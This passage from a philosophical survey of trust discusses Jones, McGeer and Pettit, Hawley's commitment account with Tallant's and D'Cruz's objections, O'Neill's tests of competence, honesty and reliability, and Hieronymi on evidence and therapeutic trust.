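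Jones came to think that her own reply about strangers had made the word "goodwill" meaningless. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she argues that if goodwill means friendly feeling, the account is far too restrictive. If it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it becomes "a meaningless catch all" for any positive motive, even one that isn't directed at the trustor. Requiring only that a trustworthy person have no ill will doesn't help either, because Jones may snarl at the whole world on a bad morning and still come through for some of the people who are counting on her.

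Baier's remarks on parents raise the same problem. She says a child who feels less loved than her siblings may still have good reason to trust her parents with her health and success, because they care about these out of pride or a wish to perpetuate the family name. These motives are hard to call goodwill towards the child without stretching the term, and they look a lot like the self-interest Hardin appealed to.

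Jones asks why people need a concept of trustworthiness when they already have one of reliability, instead of looking for a better definition of goodwill. People build embankments against dangerous rivers, but a river can't take anyone's plans into account. Dogs can anticipate what other dogs will do. Share traders go further, since each tries to guess what the others expect everyone else to do, but none of them supposes that the others will act for the sake of those who depend on them. People can also treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. Jones thinks we call people trustworthy to pick out this response and encourage it, because nobody can achieve much alone.

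On her new account, B is trustworthy towards A in a certain domain if he is competent in it and would take the fact that A was counting on him there as a compelling reason to act. A stronger reason can outweigh a compelling one, but not easily, so if B lets A down he must have a good excuse. He needn't think "she is counting on me". He might think "I said I'd sort it out", and much of the time he may act from habit. But he must notice when A is counting on him, and roughly for what. People who notice too little let others down without realising it, and those who see reliance everywhere become meddlers, a little like the babysitter with the purple paint.

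In this account, goodwill is still one of several explanations for why people respond to others' reliance on them. B may take A's reliance seriously out of friendship, while a doctor may take her patients' reliance seriously because she is conscientious. Jones argues that fear can't have this role. A frightened man keeps track of what a bully expects, but only to avoid punishment. If he knew he could safely ignore the bully on some occasion, the bully's reliance would no longer matter to him.

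Jones applies the same test to self-interest, using a story that Hardin takes from *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer make money together out of army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement. Jones concludes that the officer's reliance never gave Trifonov a reason to act, since Trifonov met the officer's expectations only while he profited from doing so. Hardin could reply that his theory predicts this, because Trifonov had no further interest in the relationship. They would then disagree about whether Trifonov was trustworthy in the years when he behaved well, and Jones's answer that he wasn't is the more natural one.

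Her account also helps explain trust among strangers. B doesn't need to like A, share her values or have a continuing relationship with her, although A can't expect her reliance to move him towards something he actively opposes. In the one-off Trust Game, which Hardin's theory struggled to explain, Francesca's decision to hand over her $20 could by itself give George a reason to return some of the money. Jones shows that people can respond this way, but it would take experiments to find out how often they do.

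The confidence trickster remains a problem, however. In a note, Jones says the trust that best fits her account is an expectation that the other person will be "directly and favourably moved by the thought that you are counting on them". Madoff expects this of his victim, so removing goodwill from the account does not exclude him.

### When the trustee does not know

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit (2017) add a normative expectation. On their account, A trusts B when she relies on him to do something and expects him to do it at least partly because she is relying on him. The expectation is normative because she holds him to it and doesn't merely predict it. B may also have other motives, such as showing off his air miles. Madoff can predict that his victim will help him, but unless he has deceived himself too, he can't think that she ought to.

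McGeer and Pettit had earlier given different explanations of why being trusted motivates people. According to the notes to *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Pettit explained it in 1995 by people's desire for esteem, and McGeer argued in 2008 that seeking esteem is a manipulative and unstable motive. She thought instead that hopeful trust gives people a picture of themselves as capable and responsive, which they then try to live up to. Jones also doubts that a desire for esteem will keep B focused on what A needs. For example, B might win A's admiration with a glossy itinerary but never check whether she could cancel the hotel.

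McGeer and Pettit's account and Jones's both have difficulty with trust that the trustee doesn't know about, which Baier counts as real trust. Suppose A leaves for Lisbon without telling D, who lives downstairs, but trusts him to ring the police if he hears someone breaking into her flat. D thinks she is at home and doesn't know she is relying on him, so he can't ring the police because of her reliance. If A knows he is unaware of it, she can't sensibly expect him to act for that reason, and on McGeer and Pettit's account she doesn't trust him.

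They could accept this and say that A merely relies on D, but she would surely feel more than disappointment if he recognised the sound of a burglar and turned up his television. Alternatively, they could say that A expects her reliance to move D if he ever learns of it. Jones defines trustworthiness in this conditional way, so she can call D trustworthy before anyone has asked him for anything. She says that Kant was probably trustworthy in the same sense towards the neighbours who told the time by him. But what D would do if he knew of A's reliance doesn't explain why she can expect him to ring the police this week, when he doesn't know of it. She expects it because he is decent or because he is fond of her. Baier's theory can explain this, since D can wish A well without knowing that she is away.

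A defender of McGeer and Pettit might replace the reason that has to move D, "she is relying on me", with a broader one, "she needs my help". D could act on the broader reason as soon as he heard the window break. But a kind person responds to that reason whether or not anyone trusts them, so the new condition would no longer distinguish trusting D from expecting him to be kind.

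## Trust as an expectation that a commitment will be met

If B has told A that he will book her trip, she can hold him to it whether he keeps his word out of friendship, vanity or habit. Some philosophers base their accounts of trust on this. They distinguish trust from reliance by what A is entitled to expect of B, rather than by his motives.

### Expecting that and expecting of

Holton gave an early account of this kind. On his account, trusting B involves taking a participant stance, in which A treats B as responsible for what he does and is ready to feel betrayed by him. Kant's neighbours weren't ready to feel betrayed if he slept in, so on this account they relied on him but didn't trust him.

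Holton's critics ask what justifies feeling betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Karen Jones with the objection that people sometimes fail by accident. If the airline's website crashes while B is typing in the card number, A would be wrong to feel betrayed, even though she trusted him. Holton could answer that someone who is ready to feel betrayed can still listen to excuses first, but he would need to explain which failures require an excuse.

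Hawley objects that people can take the participant stance towards each other without trust or distrust. For example, her partner might rely on her to make dinner every night, and he regards her as a responsible person. But he may know that she would hate for him to trust her to do it. If she doesn't cook one evening, he goes hungry but has no reason to feel betrayed.

Margaret Urban Walker developed Holton's idea by distinguishing two kinds of expectation. A may expect that B will turn up late, because he always does. She may also expect him to be on time, in the sense that she thinks he should be and will hold it against him if he isn't. A is mistaken if the first expectation isn't met, but B is at fault if the second isn't. Walker holds that trust involves the second kind. This helps explain why the parents who leave teenagers in charge of the house may feel let down by a party they predicted.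 They still expected the teenagers not to hold one.

Walker doesn't require the trusted person to have any particular motive. She allows goodwill, pride in one's role, an impersonal sense of obligation, and even fear of penalties, which Jones rules out. However, people can expect things of others without being entitled to. The colleague who wants B to plan her honeymoon, for example, may sincerely think that he should. Hawley therefore asks when such expectations are appropriate.

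### Commitments

Her answer is that the trustee must have a commitment. To trust B to book the trip, A must believe that he has a commitment to book it and rely on him to meet it. A distrusts B if she believes that he has the commitment but doesn't rely on him to meet it. If A thinks B has no such commitment, she neither trusts nor distrusts him to book the trip, however sure she is of what he will do.

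Hawley illustrates this with a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work because she is bad at judging quantities. Hawley plans to eat the leftovers. If the colleague is hungry one day and finishes everything, Hawley may be disappointed, but the colleague owes her no apology. In a second version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they enjoy eating together. The colleague describes what she plans to bring the next day, and Hawley says how much she is looking forward to it. If the colleague then brings nothing and Hawley goes hungry, it seems reasonable for Hawley to feel betrayed and expect an apology.

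Hawley relies on the colleague for lunch in both versions, and the colleague might like her equally well in both. The conversation makes the difference, although neither of them has promised anything. Hawley adds that feeling betrayed is reasonable to the extent that the conversation involves a commitment. The dinner case is like the first version of the lunch case, because Hawley's cooking every night doesn't commit her to cooking tomorrow, especially if she has made clear that she doesn't want her partner to count on it.

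Hawley uses "commitment" broadly. A commitment can be trivial, implicit or unwanted, and it can come with a job. According to the abstract of *Trust and Distrust*, the first chapter of her book *How To Be Trustworthy* (2019), she explains the notion without explicitly defining it. This makes her account flexible but leaves some cases hard to decide. For example, two people could easily disagree about whether a chat over sandwiches created a commitment.

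The commitment needn't be to the person who trusts. Suppose your daughter's friend promises to stay until the end of a party and drive her home. You then drink several glasses of wine, so you can no longer fetch your daughter. Hawley thinks you are trusting the friend to keep her promise to your daughter. The friend may not know that you are relying on her, which would be a problem for McGeer and Pettit's account but not for Hawley's. Similarly, if A believes that neighbours have a commitment to ring the police for one another, she can trust D, the downstairs neighbour, to do so even though he doesn't know she is in Lisbon.

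Jason D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust*, a handbook chapter with the same title as Hawley's, considers whether her account implies that a confidence trickster trusts his victim. A trickster may rely on his victim to send $1,000 because she thinks she has committed herself to sending it. Hawley replies that he doesn't trust her, because he knows that she has no genuine commitment and only believes she has one. D'Cruz accepts this reply, which also explains why the trickster doesn't distrust her if he begins to doubt that she will pay.

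### What distrust requires

Hawley thinks that a theory of trust should also explain distrust. Lewendon-Evans, in a review of *How To Be Trustworthy*, regards Hawley's use of commitment to explain distrust and betrayal as distinctive. Distrusting people is different from not relying on them. Hawley doesn't rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, and perhaps offensive, to say that she distrusts them to do it. People who discover that they have wrongly distrusted someone often owe an apology, but Hawley wouldn't owe her colleagues one if they surprised her with a bottle.

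On her account, not relying on the colleagues to buy champagne isn't distrust, because they have no commitment to buy it. Goodwill theories have more trouble explaining distrust. The obvious extension, that A distrusts B when she doesn't rely on him and expects ill will from him, leaves out cases where she distrusts him because he is careless. Baier could include indifference as well as ill will, since she also counts a lack of goodwill, but that wouldn't cover a careless friend who is very fond of the person whose flights he forgets to book.

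Ill will isn't enough for distrust either. *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Tallant, 2022) retells Hawley's example of an honourable person who campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes she didn't commit. He wishes her ill and she could never rely on his help, but he is honest and does everything in the open, so she needn't distrust him. Hawley used the case against Hardin, but it seems at least as damaging to a goodwill theory of distrust. The commitment account gives the right result, because he has never had a commitment to help her.

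Meena Krishnamurthy's work on Martin Luther King gives a historical example of distrust without ill will. As D'Cruz explains, she argues that King thought white moderates had the right reasons to act justly but that fear and inertia kept them passive. He distrusted them because he was confident they wouldn't do what justice required unless someone made them. Hawley can agree that this was distrust, provided the moderates had a commitment to justice, as many of them would have claimed.

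### Choosing someone else

Hawley's definition seems to count some people as distrustful who aren't. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), Tallant imagines a shopper, Hilary, who knows that an online retailer has promised to deliver in time for Christmas and has always done so before. She buys the present from a local shop instead, because it is cheaper there and she likes to support local businesses. She clearly doesn't distrust the retailer, but Hawley's definition implies that she does, because she believes it has a commitment to deliver on time and doesn't rely on it to do so.

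Hawley might have denied that people can trust or distrust a retailer. According to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups because she doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applied to it. But Tallant has another case that involves only friends. Alice promises to water Ethel's plants while Ethel is on holiday. An hour later Alistair makes the same offer. Ethel chooses Alistair, who has been having a hard time and could do with a reason to leave the house.

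Hawley could reply that once Ethel turns Alice down, Alice no longer has a commitment to water the plants, so Ethel doesn't distrust her. But this doesn't explain why, if Alice asks, "Don't you trust me?", Ethel can honestly say that she does. Tallant proposes that we distrust someone only when our reason for not relying on them is doubt about whether they can be relied on. Trust can then include the belief that Alice would water the plants if Ethel asked her to. Hawley could accept both changes without giving up the idea of commitment.

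In his later article, Tallant adds a case in which someone relies without trusting. Elizabeth has ordered food for a work dinner on which her promotion may depend. Then a friend texts her that the caterers are sincere but hopelessly incompetent. It is too late to make other arrangements, so she carries on and hopes for the best. She still believes the caterers have a commitment and still relies on them, but she no longer trusts them.

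According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley says that to trust someone to do something, it is enough to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it. If this belief is also necessary, the problem is solved because Elizabeth doesn't trust the caterers, but then the parents of the unreliable teenagers don't trust their children either. Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, avoids choosing between these two cases by distinguishing trust as an activity of relying on someone from trust as a mental state of assurance. The parents and Elizabeth both rely on people without feeling assured. For Kirton, distrust is a wariness that replaces the assurance, and a wary person may still rely on someone because she has no alternative. This fits Elizabeth better than Hawley's definition of distrust, which requires her not to rely on the caterers.

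### The financier

D'Cruz describes a financier who buys insurance on other people's loans, so that he makes money when the borrowers default. He believes they have a commitment to repay, but he doesn't rely on them to meet it. By Hawley's definition he distrusts them, which seems odd because he hopes they will default.

Tallant's first amendment doesn't help, since the financier refuses to rely on the borrowers precisely because he doubts that they will pay. In 2022 Tallant added that distrust requires uncertainty. In his example, Marcy has told Jack that she will lie about having poisoned Sam. Tallant thinks that Jack doesn't distrust her to tell the truth, because he knows that she will lie. But the financier probably isn't certain that any given borrower will default, so he would still count as distrusting them. The requirement also implies that King didn't distrust the moderates, since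 he was confident that they would fail, and this is a serious drawback even though the requirement gets Marcy's case right.

D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be a defensive response to a threat. Hawley could easily adopt this, because it matches the condition that A can trust B only if A is vulnerable to B. The bank that made the loans has reason to fear a default, while the financier has reason to fear that everyone will pay on time. So even if both made the same forecast, only the bank could distrust the borrowers.

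Hawley could also insist that the financier does distrust them. Suppose a borrower who has never missed a payment finds out about the bet. If the financier was betting on a fall in house prices, the borrower has little to complain about. But if he had judged the borrower to be the sort of person who stops paying debts, the borrower might well feel insulted and want an apology. By Hawley's own test, this looks like distrust. The case therefore depends on why the financier expects defaults, and is a weaker objection to the idea of commitment than it first appears.

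D'Cruz raises a similar question about competence with the example of a nephew who has just earned his law degree and begs to represent you in a difficult case. You don't doubt his commitment, but you turn him down because he is inexperienced. Hawley's definition implies that you distrust him. D'Cruz thinks this is right if the nephew ought to have recognised his own limits, but is less sure about other versions of the story. Hawley does connect trustworthiness with such limits, since she thinks trustworthy people avoid taking on commitments they won't meet. On this view, the keen but muddled B may already have done something wrong when he offered to book the flights.

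### The sailors

Andrew Kirton's main counterexample involves a commitment that the trustor wants broken. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an enlisted man's ship sinks, leaving the officers fairly safe in lifeboats while he and the other enlisted men struggle in the water. The navy rescuers are committed to saving officers first, but he trusts them to ignore that commitment. They follow their orders, he nearly drowns, and he feels betrayed.

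If Hawley is right, it is hard to see how the man could have trusted the rescuers to do this. One reply is that he only relied on them, so his sense of betrayal was understandable but mistaken, though few people would want to tell him that. Alternatively, Hawley could say that the rescuers also had a commitment, as fellow sailors or simply as rescuers, to save whoever was in most danger, and that the man trusted them to put it ahead of their other commitment. Her notion of commitment is broad enough to allow this, since it includes implicit commitments and those that come with a role.

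This reply is more convincing, but it makes the account harder to test. If Hawley can find a commitment wherever someone feels betrayed, "commitment" risks becoming as empty as Jones thought "goodwill" had become. Hawley needs evidence of the commitment that doesn't depend on the man's feelings, such as a custom among sailors of rescuing people in the water first. Without it, rival accounts explain the case better. On Walker's view, the man expected his rescuers to do what they should, which he thought was to save drowning men before men in boats. Jones could say that he expected his need for help to be a compelling reason for them to act.

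### Whether trust is moral

Tallant would describe the sailor's trust in terms of what people ought to do. On his account, A trusts B to book the trip if she believes that he ought to book it and would do so if called upon. Commitments usually create obligations, so his account often agrees with Hawley's. Hawley separates the two with a story set in the Wild West. Two armed strangers meet in the desert, where everyone knows that the town's fragile truce doesn't apply. Each has a moral obligation to let the other live, but neither has made a commitment to do so. Hawley therefore thinks that trust and distrust would both be out of place, and that a stranger who shoots has many vices but isn't untrustworthy.

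Tallant replies that this shows at most that trust in the desert would be inappropriate, not that it would be impossible. One of the strangers might believe that travellers shouldn't shoot each other, and so leave his gun in its holster. He would then be trusting the other, however unwisely. This is a fair point about what trust is, but it doesn't affect Hawley's claim about when trust is appropriate. Her claim also fits Baier's strangers in the library, who arguably have an implicit commitment to leave other readers in peace.

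The desert case matters because critics accuse some theories, including McLeod's, of moralising trust by requiring a moral motive. They say the same of Nickel's earlier view that trusting someone means ascribing a moral obligation to them. Nancy Nyquist Potter goes further and treats full trustworthiness as a virtue, a settled disposition to take proper care of what others entrust to us. Jones objects that someone whom two people trust to do incompatible things may have to be untrustworthy to one of them, yet nobody can be required to show a vice. Potter can answer that such a person is untrustworthy only in that relationship and still has the virtue.

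Hawley's account is less open to the charge. The burglars dividing their takings have made a commitment, and each can trust the other to keep it without thinking him decent. If B promises the same evening to A and to his sister, he will have to break one promise, and Hawley can say that B went wrong by making both.

### Willingness without a motive

On Hawley's account, B is trustworthy about the trip if he does what he is committed to doing, even if he does it to show off his air miles. A can trust him if she thinks he has the commitment and will meet it, without believing that the commitment will be his reason for acting. Willingness then means being disposed to do what he has committed himself to, for whatever reason. This is close to Gambetta's view of willingness, except that A also has a claim on B and can demand an explanation if he fails.

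On Hawley's account, the verdict on Trifonov, the merchant who kept the officer's money, therefore differs from Jones's. Each time Trifonov returned a loan in the early years, he met his commitment and was trustworthy in that respect, even though he was acting for profit. He became untrustworthy when he kept the last loan. Jones's verdict may describe his character better, but Hawley is describing trustworthiness in a specific matter.

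The sexist employer is a harder case for Hawley. He meets his commitments about pay and holidays, and the women he employs would have a complaint against him if he stopped paying them, so they trust him rather than merely rely on him. But if they stopped trusting him when they learned his motive, Hawley could agree with them only if he had broken some commitment, perhaps one that employers have to treat their staff as colleagues. He might keep even that commitment in everything he does and break it only in his thoughts. If he has broken no commitment, Hawley has to say that he is contemptible but trustworthy, which is a real drawback of leaving motives out.

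Motives still matter in practice on her account, because A has to judge both whether B has a commitment and whether he will meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an implicit or unwelcome commitment may be poor evidence of what the trustee will do. If B agreed to book the trip only because A asked him in front of his friends, he is committed to it, but A would be wise to find out how he feels about it before she hands over her card.

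## O'Neill on judging who is trustworthy, and in what

A has to decide whether to hand over her card before she knows what B will do with it, so she needs a way to judge him. Onora O'Neill, a moral philosopher who draws on Kant and sits in the House of Lords, starts from decisions like this one. According to the University of Cambridge's *O'Neill 1*, a case study of her influence on public debate, she asks how people can trust well rather than directly asking what trust is. Trusting well means placing trust in those who deserve it in a given matter and refusing it to those who don't.

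### More trust is the wrong aim

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) questioned the common belief that Britain was in a crisis of trust. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said that three parts of the usual view are misconceived: the claim that trust has declined, the aim of having more of it, and the task of rebuilding it.

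The evidence for a decline in trust comes mostly from opinion polls. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* cites a 2007 poll in which 90 per cent of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and only 18 per cent said this of journalists. She doubts that such answers mean much. If someone asked whether you trust fishmongers, you would sensibly reply "To do what?", and then say that you trust some but not others. She trusts a certain primary school teacher to teach the reception class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. She might trust her most talkative friend to keep a conversation going but not to keep a secret, or her GP to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. Respondents have to average such judgments to give the pollster an answer.

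In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill adds that people often act more trustingly than they talk. They say they don't trust hospital consultants, but complain when the hospital delays their operations. People who really mistrusted tap water could boil it or buy bottled water, yet nearly everyone drinks from the tap. She concedes that where people can't opt out, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Even where they can, drinking the water shows only that they rely on it. They may be counting on inspectors, or on the company's fear of a lawsuit, like Baier's shoppers who count on security guards to deter people from poisoning the food.

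Her objection to the aim of increasing trust is stronger. Bernie Madoff's clients, some of them professionals who handed him billions, trusted too much. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they thought it more dangerous than measles trusted too little. More trust would have helped the parents but hurt Madoff's clients, so it makes no sense to aim for more trust overall. Nor can anyone directly rebuild other people's trust, because those people choose whether to give it. B can be trustworthy and show A that he is, but she decides whether to trust him.

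In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), O'Neill says that surveys of trust are useful to political parties and advertisers, who want to influence people's attitudes, but not to someone who wants to place her own trust well. The respondents may be mistaken. In 2009, O'Neill had replied "they jolly well can" to the suggestion that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

### Competent, honest and reliable

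O'Neill proposes that A should ask whether B is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a briefing for businesses, O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) explain these as competence at the relevant tasks, honesty in the claims and commitments a person makes, and reliability in being competent and honest. They call these standards indispensable, though not the only ones that matter.

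A person can have some of the qualities of competence, honesty and reliability but lack others. O'Neill has competent, honest friends whom she wouldn't trust to post a letter because they are forgetful. Other friends overestimate what they can do. She doesn't think she has many friends who are competent and reliable but extremely dishonest, though she admits she may not have spotted them yet.

Competence means the same here as in McLeod's conditions for trust, and honesty and reliability together cover most of what she means by willingness. If B says he will book the trip, he is honest if he intends to, and reliable if he still acts on that intention when Thursday evening comes. The forgetful friend doesn't fit neatly under either of McLeod's headings, because he is willing to post the letter and able to put it in a box. This matters to A because a reminder would help a forgetful B, while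 teaching him to read fare conditions or promising him dinner would not.

Someone can also be honest without being willing to help. The man who campaigns openly to have Hawley imprisoned is honest, and may be competent and reliable too, but she would be foolish to ask him for help. O'Neill's tests allow for this because A applies them to something B has claimed or undertaken, and the campaigner has never undertaken to help. This is close to Hawley's view that trust concerns commitments, and neither philosopher requires goodwill.

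The sexist employer might also pass these three tests, if he pays the women on time and has never lied about why he hired them. O'Neill also lists motivation in her 2009 lecture, and his would count against him, but she leaves it out of the 2013 talk and the 2017 briefing. The shorter list is easier to use because motives are hard to discover, but it gives A less help in predicting what B will do when his circumstances change. For example, Trifonov would have passed all three tests until the officer's posting ended.

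Honesty matters more than competence and reliability in one respect, because much of what A knows about B's competence and reliability comes from B himself. O'Neill calls deception "the real enemy of trust". A passer-by who sincerely gives the wrong directions is irritating, but he isn't a deceiver, and neither is someone who sincerely takes on a job that is beyond him. Madoff was a deceiver, and he got away with his fraud for almost two decades. O'Neill points out that untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, because an offer that anyone can see through will fail. A's evidence is therefore likely to be worst when she most needs it. The Madoff case is a good argument against simply wanting more trust, but it gives little reason to think that careful judgment would have saved his investors.

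### Evidence for the wrong people

Governments and employers have tried to make professionals more trustworthy by checking on them. In Britain they introduced performance targets, detailed record-keeping and league tables, which spread from financial auditing to schools, hospitals, universities and the police. O'Neill objects that much of this damages the work it is meant to improve. A midwife told her, for example, that doing the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby.

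People who set targets also tend to choose what is easy to measure. If one exam board sets easier papers, a school has a reason to switch to it even if the syllabus is worse. A hospital can shorten its waiting list by concentrating on quick procedures, regardless of what its patients most need. Similarly, if A judged B only by how much money B saved, B would have a reason to book the flight at five in the morning.

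In the audit lecture, O'Neill also objects that records of performance that help managers, boards and regulators hold people to account may be useless to the public in deciding whom to trust. Her example is a signed medical consent form, which protects the hospital from liability even if the patient couldn't understand it. In American hospital dramas, one doctor shouts to another, "Have you consented her?", as though consent were something doctors do to patients. A short, honest account of the operation might give the patient a better reason to trust her surgeon, but it wouldn't meet the official standard.

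Simplifying the records doesn't always solve the problem. Anyone can read a league table that ranks schools by their exam passes, but it gives a good grade the same weight in every subject. O'Neill doesn't object to checking itself. Investors can learn something from a clean audit, and parents from a school inspection. Under what she calls intelligent accountability, institutions would keep some freedom to run themselves and would explain their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to judge them. She recognises that the public would then have to trust those judges, and asks who will guard the guardians.

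Part of her case is weak. She observes that reported trust fell as accountability became stricter over the decades, and suggests that in any other field this would make us suspect the remedy. Yet she also thinks that polls are a bad guide to trust, and in 2013 she said that their results had changed little over time. In the Reith Lectures she uses the comparison to judge the reforms by their own standard, which is fair, but it doesn't show that audit caused mistrust, because a run of scandals could have caused both the mistrust and the stricter audit. Her examples from schools and hospitals are better evidence, because they show how a target can give conscientious people a reason to do worse work.

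### Evidence that A can check

O'Neill thinks publishing more information is not enough, because the public may be unable to find it, follow it or assess it. She wants people to be able to trace a claim to whoever made it and question them. Socrates refused to write down his philosophy partly because a text can reach readers who cannot question its author. Reading more newspapers does not replace such questioning when they all copy the same story. A is in a better position with B, because she can ask him why the hotel costs what it does and whether he looked at others.

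Someone deciding whether to trust can also ask questions before agreeing to anything. *O'Neill 1* traces O'Neill's view of trust to the account of autonomy in her books, including *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, where autonomy is more than the freedom to choose. In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill says that informed consent matters because it shows that nobody deceived or coerced the person consenting. This applies to buying apples or getting a haircut as well as to surgery. But trust cannot be based on consent, because people usually have to trust somebody's information before they can consent to anything.

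An offer can be some of the best evidence that someone is trustworthy. The shop where O'Neill buys her socks will take them back without asking questions, and she says she trusts it because it has made itself vulnerable to her. A bad shop would find this offer hard to imitate. Suppose a shop makes £3 on each pair a customer keeps and loses £2 on each pair returned. If customers return one pair in ten, the shop makes an average of £2.50 a pair, but if they return seven in ten, it loses an average of 50p a pair.

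The refund also means that customers lose almost nothing if the socks are bad. In the earlier decision rule, it raises p and lowers L. Only the rise in p gives a customer a reason to trust the shop, since she might buy socks from a shop she thought dishonest if she was sure of a refund.

A good record can be harder to interpret. In *Trust as a Commodity*, Dasgupta (1988) treats a reputation as an asset that people invest in. Honest and dishonest people both invest in it, so both may behave honestly for a time, though for different reasons. Madoff's early investors, for example, could truthfully report that he had paid them.

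### Whether evidence takes the place of trust

O'Neill's advice to look for evidence seems to conflict with much of what others say about trust. Manzini and colleagues hold that the more evidence A has to support her expectations, the less she needs to trust. Baier calls trust a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy. Dasgupta uses "trust" for cases where A must act before she can monitor what B does. O'Neill herself says that we don't need to trust where we have guarantees or proofs. Whether these views conflict with her advice depends on when A gets her evidence and how much freedom B still has then.

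Before she gives B the card, A could ask a mutual friend about a trip B arranged last year. Suppose the answer raises her estimate of p from 0.7 to 0.95. B remains free to decide how to book the trip, and he could still lose her money. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, distinguishes two ways of measuring trust, which give opposite results here. On the more liberal measure, people trust to the extent that they risk betrayal. A now trusts B less, because he is less likely to let her down and so she risks less. Hieronymi defends what she calls the purist's measure, on which people trust to the extent that they believe the other person will come through, provided the belief rests on that person's trustworthiness. A trusts B more on this measure, because the friend's answer strengthened her belief that he will come through.

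Manzini and colleagues are right that evidence reduces the uncertainty A has to accept when she trusts B. That doesn't mean she trusts B less, and they don't appear to think it does, since they call trust justified when it is well founded given the evidence.

Not every kind of evidence leads to trust, however. On Hieronymi's account, A's belief has to rest on B's own reasons for acting, not on a forecast of his behaviour. A must also have a background assumption that B is trustworthy, which O'Neill's tests could support. But Hieronymi, unlike O'Neill, suggests that A may need no evidence for this assumption, only an absence of evidence against it. That suits the strangers in Baier's library, but anyone about to send £900 to a stranger would do better to follow O'Neill and look for evidence that the stranger is trustworthy.

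Baier's warning is about trust that already exists. If B found out that A had phoned his former flatmates to ask whether he had ever stolen from them, he might be hurt even if they all spoke in his favour, whereas a plumber wouldn't mind A phoning his former customers. O'Neill can accept this, because she says she may trust her friends wholeheartedly without wishing to know everything about their private lives. She already has evidence from years of ordinary contact, so she doesn't need to investigate them.

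Once B has started, A could have her bank notify her of every payment. Dasgupta's description still applies to whatever B does before a notification arrives, and to anything the notification doesn't show, such as whether he compared hotels. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust in which a person stops questioning whether someone or something can do its job, as a climber does with her rope. This attitude rules out constant checking but allows checking beforehand. The climber may inspect her rope on the ground so that she can stop thinking about it on the cliff.

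Close monitoring can also prevent A from learning whether she could do without it. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is conscientious and always deals fairly with her, and a 30 per cent chance that he is an opportunist who deals fairly whenever she is watching but only half the time when she isn't. If she monitors three trips and he is fair each time, her estimate should stay at 70 per cent, because an opportunist would have done the same. If she leaves him alone and finds out afterwards that he was fair all three times, it should rise to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.125), or about 95 per cent.

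This resembles O'Neill's description of how people ordinarily come to trust each other. They ask a few questions, begin to place some trust, and then extend or reduce it as they see how the other person performs. It works only if A finds out what B did. It also fails if the opportunist behaves well over small sums while he waits for a large one.

A guarantee goes further than monitoring. If A picked the flights and the hotel herself, and set up her card so that it could pay for nothing else, B would have nothing left to decide. Manzini and colleagues follow Graham in preferring assurances to trust when people can't judge the motives of those they deal with, especially if the two sides' interests may conflict. O'Neill doesn't object to such measures, but she thinks that no guarantee is complete and that every guarantee ultimately depends on trust. Here, A would be trusting the bank to enforce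 the limits on her card.

### The teenager and the car

Therapeutic trust is hard to fit into O'Neill's approach. Parents might lend a teenager the car to make her more responsible. If they are trusting her, and are right to, then trusting well can't be only a matter of judging who is already trustworthy.

Hieronymi would say that the parents entrust the car to the teenager without fully trusting her to drive it carefully. They may have excellent reasons for handing over the keys, since it might do her good or save them another trip to the soccer field, but neither reason bears on how she will drive. People can't believe something just because it would be useful to believe it. If fully trusting the teenager means believing that she will drive carefully, the parents can't fully trust her just because it would be good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise raises the possibility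 that people can't will themselves to trust without any evidence.

Holton thinks that people can decide to trust. In a drama-class exercise called a trust circle, someone shuts her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. He says she can decide to trust them even if she is very unsure that they will catch her. Hieronymi replies that she has only decided to fall. Hieronymi's argument is clearer in a case that requires no action. Suppose a friend accused of something asks you to trust her when she says she is innocent. You could give her the benefit of the doubt and act as though she were innocent, but she wants you to believe her, and you can't do that by deciding to.

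In another of Hieronymi's examples, you and she have agreed to meet for dinner. You hear that all her friends are celebrating at her favourite restaurant that evening, and you doubt that she will come, but you go anyway. When she arrives and learns of this, she is less impressed by your decision to go than bothered by your doubt. Holton can fairly reply that going at all took some trust, and Hieronymi agrees that going was more trusting than staying at home. They disagree about whether deciding to rely on someone despite doubt is enough for trust.

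The teenager is a harder case than the accused friend, because lending her the car may change what she does. If the parents think she would normally have a 60 per cent chance of driving carefully, but an 85 per cent chance if she knows they are counting on her, then the effect of trusting her is evidence about how she will drive. Hieronymi's argument doesn't exclude this reason, since it bears on whether the parents' belief that she will drive carefully is true. But parents often expect the improvement to come over months, which doesn't reduce the risk to the car tonight.

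They can still be right to lend her the car. Suppose they value a careful drive at 10 and a damaged car would be a loss of 40, so they would normally need p, the probability that she drives carefully, to be above 0.8. If they put p at 0.7, they lose 5 on average by lending the car. But if the loan also has a one in four chance of making her more responsible in the long run, and they value that at 40, it adds 10 on average, and they come out 5 ahead with p still at 0.7.

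O'Neill's approach can be extended to this decision, although her tests don't settle it. The parents need evidence about how their daughter responds to responsibility, perhaps from the last time they left her in charge of the house. They would be judging whether she is trustworthy now and whether she is likely to become so.

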